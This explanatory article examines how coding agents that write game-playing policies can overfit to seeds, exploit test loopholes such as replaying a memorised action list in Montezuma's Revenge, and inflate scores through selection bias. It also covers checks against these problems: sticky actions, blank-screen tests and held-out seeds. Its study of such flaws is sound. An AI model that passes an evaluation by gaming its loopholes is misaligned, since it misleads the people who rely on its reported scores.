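# Overfitting to seeds and test loopholes in policies written by coding agents, and the checks against them

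## How a coding agent writes a policy, and what its score measures

A coding agent is a language model with tools for writing files, running programs and reading their output. Researchers have begun to use them to write programs that play video games, drive simulated robots or control the flow of a fluid. The agent writes a program, runs it, reads the score and rewrites it, over many rounds and usually with little human help. The language model's weights stay fixed and no new neural network is trained, so the agent has to record what it learns about the task in readable code and notes. Jiayi Weng, who maintains EnvPool, a library that runs game environments for AI research, named this procedure heuristic learning in the May 2026 blog post *Learning Beyond Gradients*.

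The score of such a program can rise because the program has become better at the task. It can also rise because the program fits the few runs on which the agent tried it, or because it satisfies the test without doing what the test's designer intended. Weng acknowledges the danger and names three checks against it: simplifying the code, re-running old cases, and scoring on many random seeds.

### The terms, in one small game

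In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up into six rows of coloured bricks. Higher bricks are worth more points and make the ball faster, and the player loses a life when the ball drops past the paddle. The player wins at 864 points, according to the rules for the Atari experiments in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026).

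The game is the *environment*, the simulator in which a program acts. At each step it supplies an observation, accepts an action and returns a reward. The observation may be the screen image or, in some of Weng's runs, the 128 bytes of the console's memory. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action from what it has observed. A crude policy can be one line of code that moves the paddle left when the ball is to its left and right otherwise. A policy may also keep a memory, such as a count of the steps since the last brick fell. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that write policies, includes this memory in its definition of a policy. An *episode* is one run of the policy from start to end, and its score is the sum of the rewards.

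The randomness in an episode comes from the *seed*, the starting number from which a computer calculates its "random" numbers. With the same seed, and a policy that adds no randomness of its own, the episode repeats exactly. A new seed may change the ball's path or, in a maze game, the positions of the walls and the key. How much a seed changes depends on the environment and its settings.

### The loop

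Weng first asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a strategy that solves Breakout. The result was mediocre, and it was hard to tell why from the score alone. The agent might have misunderstood the action codes, the program might have misread the screen, the evaluation might have been faulty, or the strategy might have been weak. Weng then asked Codex to maintain a whole cycle of experiments and hand over more than a policy file.

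Codex began the cycle by spending 32 steps inspecting the observations and actions, and further tests established that action 2 moves the paddle right and action 3 moves it left. It then wrote detectors, which are code that turns raw observations into quantities such as ball position. It found the paddle, ball and bricks by their colours in the image, then used those positions as labels to search the console's memory for the bytes that tracked them. Next it wrote the policy, which uses the detectors to predict where the ball will come down, including side-wall bounces, and sends the paddle there. It ran full episodes and logged each trial with its score, the steps spent and a note. To see how the program failed, it made videos and reviewed them along with the last steps of each trace, then edited the code. The cycle ends with simplifying the code and re-running old cases. In a later batch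 over 57 Atari games, the prompt required simplification after every new best score.

Other groups have described the same loop more formally. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, split what the agent revises into the executable policy and a "development state" of tools, tests, records and memory. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, list seven stages. Six of them either closely match steps in Weng's cycle or only save effort, for example by stopping a run that is clearly going badly. The seventh, validation, is missing from Weng's outline. It tests the surviving programs on seeds that the search did not use, on longer episodes or in related environments.

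Edits often make a program worse. *Code to Control* (2026), which also has a language model write Atari controllers, found that 72% of 360 episodes scored below the best controller the same run had already produced, and 28% scored more than a quarter lower than the episode just before. In one competition game, Yang and colleagues saw two of an agent's revisions drop to ranks 46 and 43 in a run that eventually reached rank 2. The agent went back to its best version before trying again. Anyone who runs such a loop has good reason to keep the best version so far, and the published score is then usually that version's.

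### From 99 points to 864

Weng's Breakout policy is the best-documented example of how single code changes affect a score. The first complete version, which computed where the ball would land from the memory bytes, scored 99. The next version in the log, marked "no tunnel offset", removed an adjustment to the paddle's aim and scored 387.

The version that scored 387 points returned the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a repeating route that never cost a life and never reached a new brick. Codex found this in the video and the trace, and added a loop breaker. After 1,024 steps without a point, the program shifts its predicted landing spot by 12 pixels to one side, later by 12 to the other, then by 6 each way, so that the ball leaves the paddle at a different angle. With this change, the program scored 507 points.

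The program next failed on fast balls low on the screen, because it aimed too far ahead of them and the paddle drifted away. Codex added a special case that aims three steps ahead of such balls, instead of the six used in the general chasing rule, and the score went to 839.

Codex tried several adjustments that did nothing to gain the last 25 points. By Weng's account, two late-game rules then raised the score from 839 to 864, the maximum. Both start at 432 points, when the first of two walls of bricks is gone. One fades out the loop breaker's shift as the ball comes within eight steps of the paddle, because the shift had been pulling the paddle away from the last bricks. The other corrects the paddle's assumed position by two pixels, to allow for the one-step delay between an action and its effect. But the published command for 864 also raises the episode limit from 27,000 to 108,000 steps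 and lets a rule about the balance of the remaining bricks take effect from 432 points, so comparing it with the command for 839 does not show which change caused the gain.

Codex later moved the controller to a version that reads only the screen image. It scored 310, then 428, then 864, after seven episodes and 14,504 steps. Weng calls this a transfer because the strategy already existed. The image version reached the maximum only when the fading rule applied throughout the game. Applying the rule only from 432 points on, which had helped the earlier version, hindered this one.

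The final memory-based version scored 864 in each of three episodes. The commands that reproduce the scores of 387, 507, 839 and 864 each run a single episode, on seed 0.

Others had language models write Atari policies before Weng did. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), Kuang, Rong and colleagues had a model revise Python programs for Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, using execution traces and written comments on the score. Their Breakout program scored 353. Nie and colleagues, including several of the same people, later worked on eight games and evaluated Breakout on one episode of 4,000 steps.

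### True score, measured score and the gap between them

Write R(p, s) for the score of policy p in the episode that seed s produces. The *true score* of the policy is its expected score over the whole distribution D from which seeds come:

J(p) = E[R(p, s)], with s drawn from D.

Nobody can run every seed, so J(p) stays unknown except in toy cases. What the agent reads is the *measured score*, the mean over the n seeds that it happened to run:

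Ĵ(p) = [R(p, s₁) + R(p, s₂) + … + R(p, sₙ)] / n.

Both definitions are standard in this work. Garnier and colleagues define their search goal as the highest expected score over environments and seeds. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which studies programs shared by several players, averages returns over a set of seeds and feeds the result back to the language model that writes the next version.

The two numbers can differ widely when n is small. Weng reports the scores on ten seeds for a program that plays a battle scenario in VizDoom, a first-person shooting environment. The scores range from 440 to 715, with a mean of 557, although the code was the same in all ten episodes. With n = 1, an agent could have taken any of those scores as the program's quality.

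Noise of this kind goes in both directions. If the agent finishes the policy before anyone draws the seeds, each R(p, sᵢ) has expectation J(p), and so has their mean. The measured score is then too high about as much as it is too low, and the error averages out to zero. This argument breaks down once the agent has seen results on s₁ to sₙ and edited the program in response, because p now depends on the very seeds that score it. Seeds whose results the agent sees while it revises are *development seeds*. The *generalisation gap* is the mean score on them minus the true score:

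gap(p) = Ĵ(p) on the development seeds − J(p).

A toy case shows how large the gap between measured and true score can be. Suppose a ball falls once, to the left or right with equal probability, and a catch scores 1. The agent develops on one seed, where the ball falls left, and writes a program that always moves left. Its measured score is 1 and its true score is 1/2, so the gap is 1/2. With five development seeds, the same program would get a perfect score only if all five balls fell left, which has probability 1/32.

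A single positive gap may be luck. *Seed overfitting* refers only to a gap caused by fitting the policy to its development seeds or selecting it based on its performance on them.

Since J(p) is unknown, the gap has to be estimated using *held-out seeds*, which played no part in writing or choosing the policy. *Program Distillation* (2026) keeps its test seeds separate by numbering them from 10,000 up, while its development seeds start at 0. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), the coding agent never learns the results on the held-out seeds, so those results cannot influence a later revision.

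### How a program overfits when no weights are trained

People usually meet overfitting in connection with neural networks, where an algorithm adjusts millions of weights to reduce the error on the training data. A hand-readable program with a dozen constants looks safer. But overfitting needs only a path by which accidents of the data can reach the thing that is being scored, and in heuristic learning the agent itself is that path. Garnier and colleagues write the update as

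cₖ₊₁ = A(cₖ, τₖ, J(cₖ), Lₖ).

Here cₖ is the current program, A is the coding agent, τₖ is the recorded trace of the program's run, J(cₖ) is its score, and Lₖ is the log of everything tried before. The trace, the score and the log all come from particular episodes. If an agent studies the last few dozen steps of a failure on seed 0 and adds a rule to prevent that failure, the code then contains information about seed 0.

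Weng's loop breaker shows how hard it can be to tell a general improvement from overfitting. The ball in Breakout can get stuck in a cycle, and this will hold on many seeds. But the loop breaker's values of 1,024 steps and 12 pixels come from a configuration whose published score rests on one seed, and other values might have done better on other seeds. A single edit can thus contain both a general insight and some accidental fit, and both count equally toward the score on seed 0. The same post has clearer cases of overfitting. Early versions of the VizDoom program contained branches for specific seeds, which later versions dropped, and a 400-point run on Montezuma's Revenge followed a nearly fixed route.

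Nie and colleagues observed this process in a different kind of task. Their language model revised the code of a machine-learning pipeline for Spaceship Titanic, a public prediction contest, over 20 steps. Each step trained a new model on 80% of the available data, and the language model saw the score on the remaining 20%. Over the steps, its revisions increasingly fitted the training portion at the expense of generalisation. Nie and colleagues call this "meta-overfitting" and describe it as "classical overfitting behavior even without numerical gradient descent". The evidence is thin, since they plot one run on one task and each pipeline also trained a model. But each step trained its model from scratch, so a trend across steps has to come from the edits to the code, which is also how a game-playing policy changes.

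### Weng's claim

*Learning Beyond Gradients* lists five advantages of heuristic learning over deep reinforcement learning, the usual method of training a neural network by trial and reward. The fourth is that "overfitting can be constrained". Weng concedes that heuristics in code "can still overfit to seeds, environment details, or test loopholes", but adds that "simplification, regression checks, and multi-seed evaluation provide an engineering form of regularization".

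A policy can overfit to seeds, environment details or test loopholes, but the gap defined above measures only overfitting to seeds. Environment details are fixed features of the simulator, such as the one-step delay that the Breakout policy corrects for by two pixels. A test loophole is a way to score well on a test without the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. The delay and the loophole are still there when the same simulator runs on fresh seeds, so a policy that depends on either can have a high true score and no gap.

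Simplification means removing or merging code while checking that the score does not fall. A regression check re-runs old cases after an edit to see whether anything that worked has broken. Multi-seed evaluation scores one unchanged policy on many seeds and reports the mean and the spread. These checks are loosely comparable to regularisation, which in machine learning is any measure that keeps a model from fitting the accidents of its training data, such as a penalty on large weights. A penalty acts on every update, but a regression check or a multi-seed score restrains the program only if the agent, or the person in charge, rejects the versions that do badly on it.

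Weng supports the claim with examples and an argument about software maintenance. The personal blog post includes no experiment that develops policies with and without the three checks and compares their scores on fresh seeds. Its experiments used Codex with GPT-5.4, while later studies of the same method used newer models (GPT-5.5 for Garnier and colleagues, Opus 5.5 among others for Yang and colleagues). Weng states that Codex wrote the experiment reports, so the explanation of why each Breakout change helped is at least partly the agent's account of its own work. The code and commands are public, so a reader can check the scores on seed 0, but repeating that one episode does not reduce the uncertainty about the true score.

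## Policies that memorise a seed

A policy memorises a seed when its score on that seed depends on something in its code that fits that episode and few others, such as a whole route through a game or a single number. This code is useless or harmful on most fresh seeds, so memorisation is the most direct cause of a generalisation gap. Memorisation can be hard to find because a program can store an episode without mentioning the seed.

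### Four forms, from plain to subtle

The plainest form is a *seed branch*. The program receives the seed number and keeps a special instruction for it:

```
if seed == 7:
    return LEFT
return general_rule(observation)
```

The problem is easy to see in these three lines, but a long program could hide the branch. The reliable test is to keep seed 7 in the simulator and run the policy in a separate process that never receives the seed. The episode is unchanged, so any drop in score comes from withholding the seed. In Weng's Breakout experiments, a single command passes both the seed and the policy's constants to one script, so the policy code could easily use the seed.

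An *action list* plays back stored actions in order:

```
action = ROUTE[t]
t = t + 1
return action
```

A policy that memorises a seed as a fixed list of actions is open-loop, meaning that it ignores what it observes. A closed-loop policy chooses each action from what it has just observed. A tester can detect a fixed action list by replacing every observation with a blank screen. If the program still sends exactly the same actions, it was never using the screen. Running a fresh seed is a weaker test because in some environments a new seed changes very little.

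A *start-state branch* uses the opening of the episode as a fingerprint. In a maze game that places its walls and key at random before the first step, the first screen can identify the seed as surely as the number does:

```
if t == 0: start = observation
if start in SAVED_ROUTES: return SAVED_ROUTES[start][t]
return general_rule(observation)
```

Withholding the seed number has no effect on a program that recognises the seed from its first screen and then replays a saved route. If every screen were blank, the program would fall back on its general rule, so its actions would change and it would look like a closed-loop policy. Showing it the real first screen and only blank screens after that reveals the saved route, because the program will keep taking the same actions.

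The subtlest form is a *tuned constant*, a number that happens to suit the seeds the agent tried. The loop breaker in Weng's Breakout policy, reduced to its core, has two:

```
if steps_since_point >= 1024:
    target_x = target_x + 12
return move_towards(target_x)
```

This code responds to the ball, works without the seed number and contains no stored route, so a lucky value cannot be found by reading it. Finding one requires scoring the program on fresh seeds, both with the value 12 and with nearby values such as 10 and 14. If 12 is clearly better on the development seeds but has no advantage on fresh ones, the agent fitted the number to the development seeds. The difference may be only a few points, so this comparison can take many episodes, whereas running a policy on blank screens shows within one episode whether it is replaying a list of actions.

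### A route through Montezuma's Revenge

Weng's experiments produced an action list and seed branches. The action list plays Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs through a maze of rooms, avoids traps and collects keys. Points are rare, so a program that acts at random learns almost nothing from its score. In an early attempt, described in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Codex searched over game states and cut the character's distance to the first key from 72 to 28, but the score stayed at 0.

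A later unattended run, part of the batch over 57 Atari games, reached 400 points on seed 10001 in 1,769 steps, using 86 macro-actions. A macro-action is a short stored command, such as holding a direction for a number of steps, and these averaged about 21 steps each. The batch used one frame per step, so the route takes about half a minute at the console's 60 frames per second. Weng calls it "essentially an open-loop route" and notes that the agent obtained it by repairing a recorded replay.

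Anyone who runs the published program should get the same 400 points. The result shows that a coding agent can find a working sequence in a game where an earlier search scored nothing, but it does not show that the program can play the game. Weng reports no score for the route on a second seed, and warns in the instructions for reproducing it that the result is a "boundary case" and not a general policy. Elsewhere in the post, Weng presents it as a counterexample and as evidence that some games need stronger kinds of program, with reusable macro-actions, a search that can resume from earlier states, and long-term memory.

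*Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reports that human experts average 34,900 points in the game, while ordinary reinforcement learning usually fails to leave the first room and scores 400 or less.

The agent broke no rule by storing a route. According to Weng's summary, the batch prompt forbids neural networks, reading the game's source code and using hidden state, but not a fixed list of actions. It also instructs the agent to keep going until it has used up its budget of frames, even if the score has stopped rising. In a game where a reactive program scores nothing, a stored route is an obvious way to satisfy those instructions.

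Early versions of the VizDoom battle program contained the seed branches and also used the map and information about objects. The final version has none of the three and works from the screen and a few public variables such as health and ammunition. Weng does not report the program's scores before and after the removal, so readers of the post cannot tell how much the branches contributed.

Removing them also leaves open the possibility that the program's constants are tuned to particular seeds. The agent improved the program by running ten seeds in parallel and watching the ten videos side by side, and the published result is also a score on ten seeds. The post does not say whether they were the same ten. If they were, the colour thresholds and distances in the final program may suit those ten episodes better than others.

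### Why an Atari game repeats exactly

An action list can only work if the same actions lead to the same result each time. Atari games meet this condition unusually well because the Atari 2600 console had no random source of its own. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that programmers computed random-looking numbers from a starting value fixed in the game cartridge. To add variety, some games drew a new number at every frame, including while the title screen was showing. Human players wait a slightly different time before starting each game, and this delay in effect picked the seed. Other games took their variation from the player's actions.

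A program can remove variation in timing and input by pressing start at the same frame every time and then pressing the same buttons. Researchers usually run Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package built around an emulator of the console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes almost all of the package's games as deterministic, meaning that each begins in the same state and a given sequence of actions always has the same outcome.

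The seed of an Atari episode therefore controls only the randomness that the surrounding software adds, not the game itself. Weng's experiments used the EnvPool library, whose *Atari* documentation lists two relevant settings. At each reset, the software can send up to 30 "no-ops", actions that do nothing, so that the policy takes over at a slightly different moment. It can also repeat actions at random during play, but the default probability of this is 0. Of the listed settings, then, a seed can change only the starting delay by default.

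A delay of 0 to 30 no-ops gives at most 31 different openings, however many seeds one tries. A start-state branch that could tell these openings apart and had a saved route for each would do equally well on every seed. If the seed behind Weng's Montezuma route set only the delay, and all 31 delays were equally likely, the same route would score 400 on at least one seed in 31, because seeds with the same delay would produce the same episode. If the no-ops were turned off, every seed would produce the same episode, and one action list would be enough.

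When the distribution contains only one episode, the generalisation gap of an action list is exactly zero, because the measured score and the true score are the same number. By the definitions used here, such a program has memorised its episode without overfitting to a seed. The fault is a loophole in the test, which was meant to measure how well a policy plays but can be passed by replaying a fixed list of actions. Fresh seeds cannot close this loophole because they produce the same episode.

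### Breaking a memorised sequence

If the seed adds too little variation, the evaluator has to add more. Hausknecht and Stone compared three ways to do this on 61 Atari games. They tested them on two players produced by neuroevolution, which breeds neural networks over many generations and keeps those that score well. Memorizing-NEAT evolved in fully deterministic games. Randomized-NEAT evolved with a 0.5% chance of a random action at each step, and it scored lower in games without noise but tolerated noise better. A good form of randomness would lower memorizing-NEAT's scores without much effect on randomized-NEAT's.

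Random starting delays of 0 to 499 no-ops changed memorizing-NEAT's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way, but they also hurt randomized-NEAT considerably. Replacing the chosen action with a random one hurt memorizing-NEAT drastically, even at a rate of 0.5%. Randomly repeating the last action for an extra frame hurt memorizing-NEAT just as much but barely affected randomized-NEAT. Hausknecht and Stone judged random repeats the best of the three. They plotted standardised scores pooled over all the games, so their paper does not show how many points were lost in each game.

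Machado and colleagues turned random repeats into a standard procedure called *sticky actions*. At each step the policy asks for action a. With probability ς the environment ignores the request and repeats the action it executed at the step before:

executed action at step t = a with probability 1 − ς, or the action executed at step t − 1 with probability ς.

"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" recommends setting ς, the probability that the environment repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one, to 0.25. If a policy switches to a new action and keeps choosing it, the change takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time, and later still about 6% of the time. The repetition has no effect on a policy that is holding the same button, because the repeated action is the one it chose.

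Machado and colleagues tested the procedure with the Brute, an algorithm they had designed to exploit determinism. The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and observations it has tried. In a deterministic game, one try shows exactly what a sequence is worth. The algorithm follows the best sequence so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. They compared it with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen. Each method learned for 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over the last 100 episodes.

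| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic version of Asterix, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score, while DQN lost 11%. In Space Invaders, the Brute's score fell by 90% and DQN's did not fall. Sarsa, a simpler learner, lost 19% in Space Invaders and 18% in Asterix, so sticky actions can also lower the score of a policy that does not rely on memorisation.

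Hausknecht and Stone added disturbances after the players had finished learning. Machado and colleagues had each method learn from scratch in the disturbed game, so their table shows that the Brute could not build up a good sequence there. This difference helps explain why the papers disagree about starting delays. A finished action list usually breaks when the start shifts, but an algorithm that is still learning can memorise a separate sequence for each start. Machado and colleagues warn that methods like the Brute still do well when only the starting delay varies.

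Weng's Montezuma route illustrates how fragile a list of actions is. Suppose that each of its 86 macro-actions holds one button and differs from the one before. The route then has 85 button changes, and with ς = 0.25, the chance that all of them take effect on time is 0.75 to the power of 85, or about one in 40 billion. Many late changes would do no harm, since three out of four delays last a single frame. But each delay may leave the character slightly out of place, and the next jump still comes at its stored moment, wherever the character is standing. In Breakout, by contrast, a closed-loop policy whose paddle moves one frame late can compare the positions of paddle and ball at the next frame and correct the error.

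The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. In the game Q\*bert, a single wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. If the environment substitutes random actions, the character may fall even under a good policy. With sticky actions, the policy can choose "do nothing" before the character reaches the edge, and the unwanted movement will probably stop in time. Machado and colleagues therefore preferred repeating actions to substituting random ones.

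The Arcade Learning Environment has had sticky actions on by default, at 25%, since version 0.5.0, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. But the setting depends on which software runs the game, and the game's name is not a reliable guide to it. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page gives a repeat probability of 25% for games whose names end in "v5" and 0% for those ending in "v4". EnvPool also has a game called "Breakout-v5", but it follows the v4 settings by default. Two scores on "Breakout-v5" may therefore come from different tests, only one of which uses the sticky actions that expose memorised sequences.

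Weng ran the batch of 342 searches over 57 games with sticky actions set to 0. The post describes only the Montezuma program as open-loop. Without a run that disturbs the actions, we cannot tell from the scores how many of the other programs also depend on exact timing.

### The Go-Explore dispute

Atari researchers argued over this question in 2018. On 26 November, Uber AI Labs announced Go-Explore, an algorithm that averaged over 400,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge. The previous best average for an algorithm that learned without a human demonstration was 11,347.

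Go-Explore works in two phases. In the first, it keeps an archive of places it has reached in the game and the best sequence of actions found for reaching each one. It picks a place from the archive, returns there by loading a saved emulator state, tries random actions and stores any new place or better route it finds. This produces lists of actions, which Lehman and colleagues acknowledged would break if the game began with a random delay of up to 30 no-ops. In the second phase, neural networks learn to reproduce the routes from the screen while the starting delay varies, and the published scores are for these networks.

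Critics objected that the record Lehman and colleagues claimed to have beaten with Go-Explore had been set with sticky actions, a harder test. The team replied on 3 December that random starting delays had been the usual test since at least 2015 and that they had not known of the change to sticky actions. They then tested their existing networks with sticky actions, and on 12 December published results for networks trained with sticky actions in the second phase. In the table, "game knowledge" means the first phase also used facts such as the character's position and the current room.

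| Game and version | Random starts only | Same training, tested with sticky actions | Trained and tested with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, no game knowledge | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, game knowledge | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, game knowledge | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

The networks in the middle column took the screen as input and had coped with random starts, yet the best Montezuma version lost 85% of its score when its actions became unreliable. A policy can therefore respond to what it observes and still depend heavily on one way of playing the game. The right-hand column shows that training under sticky actions recovered most of the loss in two of the three cases. Those policies were built from routes found in a deterministic game but no longer needed the game to be deterministic.

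Lehman and colleagues adapted the second phase's training method from work published earlier in 2018. In OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*, a network learned from one recorded human game and scored 74,500 points. According to *atari reset*, the notes published with the code, much of the network's play mirrors the recording, but it collected more diamonds and so beat the recording's score of 71,500.

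Critics also objected to the first phase because a robot in the real world cannot load a saved state. Lehman and colleagues replied that developers usually train in a simulator, and that searching in a deterministic game is fine if the finished policy copes with noise. They accepted that learning directly in the real world is different and proposed separate benchmarks for the two situations.

The weakness of "solve first, then make robust" is that the best route in a deterministic game may rely on timing that no policy can reproduce under noise. Results on Pitfall offer some evidence of this. The first phase found routes worth over 60,000 points, but the second could reliably produce working networks only from routes worth about 21,000. Lehman and colleagues suspected instead that the cause was rooms that look identical but call for different actions. However, in later results, one Pitfall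 network learned from a route worth 22,505 points and went on to score as much as 64,616, so it had learned skills that applied beyond the route it copied.

The full paper, *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), tested with both random starts and sticky actions. It reported mean scores of 43,763 on Montezuma's Revenge without game knowledge and 666,474 with it, and 59,494 on Pitfall. The first phase was still deterministic. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), does not need to load saved states because a learned policy takes the character back to each place. With game knowledge, it averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. Both averages are lower than in 2019, although scores were still rising when training ended.

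Weng's Montezuma program corresponds to the output of Go-Explore's first phase. A coding agent could in principle add a second phase by rewriting the route as rules that respond to the screen and testing them with sticky actions. Weng suggests new program forms for such games but does not report trying this second phase.

### Three scores of 864

The Breakout policy is harder to judge. Its final memory-based version scored 864 in each of three episodes, but the post does not give their seeds, starting delays or step counts. Without knowing how the episodes differed, we cannot tell how strongly the scores suggest that the policy works on different seeds.

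Under EnvPool's defaults, which don't include sticky actions, the three episodes could differ only in the number of no-ops at the start. Weng doesn't state in the post whether the Breakout script kept the default of up to 30. If it did, and all numbers of no-ops were equally likely, there is still about a one-in-ten chance that at least two of the three episodes started with the same number and were therefore identical.

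Even different delays may have little effect in Breakout. The game starts only when the player presses the fire button, and the Farama Foundation notes that the screen does not change before then. EnvPool's list of start-up steps puts the random no-ops before the automatic press of the fire button. If the software runs them in that order, the whole delay passes before anything moves. The delay could then affect the game only through hidden state, such as a counter that advances every frame and influences the direction of the serve. Hausknecht and Stone describe such counters in Atari games generally but do not mention Breakout.

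A Breakout policy that clears both walls of bricks scores 864, the maximum, whether it follows the same path each time or three different paths, so the scores cannot show whether the episodes differed. Scores for Weng's simulated robot programs have no such ceiling. Over five seeds, the program for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, scored between 11,735 and 12,041, so its episodes must have differed. Checking this for Breakout would require comparing the number of steps in each episode, or the path of the ball. Different step counts would show that the episodes differed. If the ball's path was identical from start to finish in all three, the three scores should count as one result.

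The Breakout policy calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, rather than replaying a list of actions. Blank screens or meaningless memory bytes would therefore ruin its play. However, its constants were tuned in a deterministic game, and it is unclear whether they would work as well with randomness. The late-game rule that shifts the paddle's assumed position by two pixels relies on the last action the policy requested. With sticky actions, the console may not have carried out that action, and the correction would then be wrong for a frame. Determinism may also have contributed to the endless loop that held the score at 387. The ball could repeat its route only because the paddle met it the same way every time, so small random delays might have broken the loop without a loop breaker.

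Running several episodes with 25% sticky actions would test both points. It would also guarantee that the episodes differ, which three runs without sticky actions do not. Weng reports no such run for Breakout.

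## Choosing the best of many noisy scores

An agent can overfit a policy to its seeds without writing any code that memorises them, by writing several versions, scoring each on a few episodes and keeping the highest scorer. That version probably won partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky on those seeds, and the luck will not carry over to new ones. *Selection bias* is the amount by which a policy's measured score overstates its true score because someone picked the policy for that score. As with a tuned constant, reading the code will not reveal this bias.

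### Ten VizDoom scores

The ten scores of the VizDoom battle program in *Learning Beyond Gradients* are enough to estimate the size of the effect. They are 545, 475, 480, 440, 690, 500, 600, 595, 530 and 715, with a mean of 557. Their standard deviation, which measures how far single episodes typically fall from the mean, is about 92. Dividing this by the square root of 10 gives a standard error of about 29, the typical error of a ten-episode mean. At this sample size, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way, from about 491 to 623.

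This interval is valid if Weng finished the program before drawing the seeds. Suppose instead that an agent writes 20 versions, all with a true score of 557, and scores each on a separate set of ten seeds. The 20 means will scatter around 557 with a standard deviation of 29. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest mean will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or about 54 points, above 557. The agent would then report a score of about 611 for a program whose true score is 557. If it had tried the versions one after another and kept each new best, the scores in its log would rise even though the program had not improved.

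The same calculation for other numbers of equally good versions gives these average biases:

| Versions tried | Bias in standard errors | Points, ten seeds each | Points, 100 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 16 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 34 | 11 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 54 | 17 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 73 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 94 | 30 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of versions. Going from 20 to 1,000 versions less than doubles it, while using ten times as many seeds cuts it by more than two thirds. Real versions also differ in quality, and if one is 200 points better than the rest, it will win with almost any luck and its score will be nearly unbiased. The risk is greatest late in a search, when the agent is choosing between small adjustments that barely affect quality.

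Weng does not say how many versions of the VizDoom program Codex scored, so we can't tell how much of the 557 is due to selection bias. Weng got the ten scores from a local rerun, but rerunning a program on the seeds used to select it would reproduce any lucky scores.

### When all versions share the same seeds

Many agents score every version on the same seeds, as Codex apparently did with seed 0 in Breakout. To see what this changes, split a score into three parts:

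R(p, s) = J(p) + a(s) + e(p, s).

Here J(p) is the true score of policy p, a(s) is how much easier or harder seed s is than average for all versions, and e(p, s) is the remaining luck specific to policy p on seed s. When all versions run on the same seeds, a(s) shifts all their means equally, so only e(p, s) can make a weaker version win.

The benefit of sharing seeds depends on ρ, the correlation between two versions' scores across seeds. For equally good versions with equal spread, sharing seeds multiplies the selection bias by the square root of 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.75, the best of 20 VizDoom programs would look 27 points too good instead of 54. The standard error of the difference between any two versions would also fall, from 41 points to 21.

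*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes 153 unattended runs in which coding agents tried to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent discovered that repeating a training recipe on the same seed still changed the loss slightly, because graphics processors do not calculate exactly the same way each time. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds. An agent that knew this could compare two recipes on the same seed and detect differences with fewer runs.

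Sharing seeds does not help if ρ is close to zero, which is quite possible in a game. One changed action can send the rest of an episode down a different path, so two equally good versions may get very different scores on the same seed. Changing a harmless constant from 12 to 13 then amounts to drawing another random score. Also, if the ten shared seeds happen to be easy, all the scores are too high, and trying more versions will not correct them. An agent that watches those ten episodes and fixes the failures it sees will make e(p, s) larger with each round, in addition to any effect of picking the maximum.

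### A bound for policies fixed in advance

Statistics offers a guarantee for choosing among many candidates, provided that nobody looks at the results while writing them. Suppose someone writes k policies before drawing n seeds, and that every score lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that a given policy's mean exceeds its true score by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the k policies is at most k times as large. Setting that total equal to a small probability d and solving for ε gives

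ε = sqrt(ln(k/d) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − d, no policy's measured score, including the winner's, is more than ε too high. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the version that covers errors in both directions, with 2k in place of k. The bound holds even if all the policies run on the same seeds, because adding up the chances of error does not require the scores to be independent.

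For 20 policies, ten seeds and d = 0.05, ε is 0.55, which is more than half the scale and too large to be useful. Reducing ε to 0.05 takes about 1,200 seeds. For 1,000 policies it takes about 2,000 seeds, so testing many more candidates requires relatively few extra seeds, as long as the candidates are fixed beforehand.

A coding agent breaks that condition in the second round, when it writes version 2 after seeing the score of version 1. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to that version. One can repair the argument by counting every program that the agent might have written, one for each possible history of scores. If the evaluator rounds scores to 100 values, there are 100¹⁹ possible histories before version 20, and the number of seeds needed for ε = 0.05 rises from 1,200 to about 18,000. A trace or a video has vastly more possible contents than a rounded score. Once the agent reads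 those, the bound soon exceeds the whole scale and guarantees nothing. (The same kind of counting applies to short programs, which is one argument for simplifying code.)

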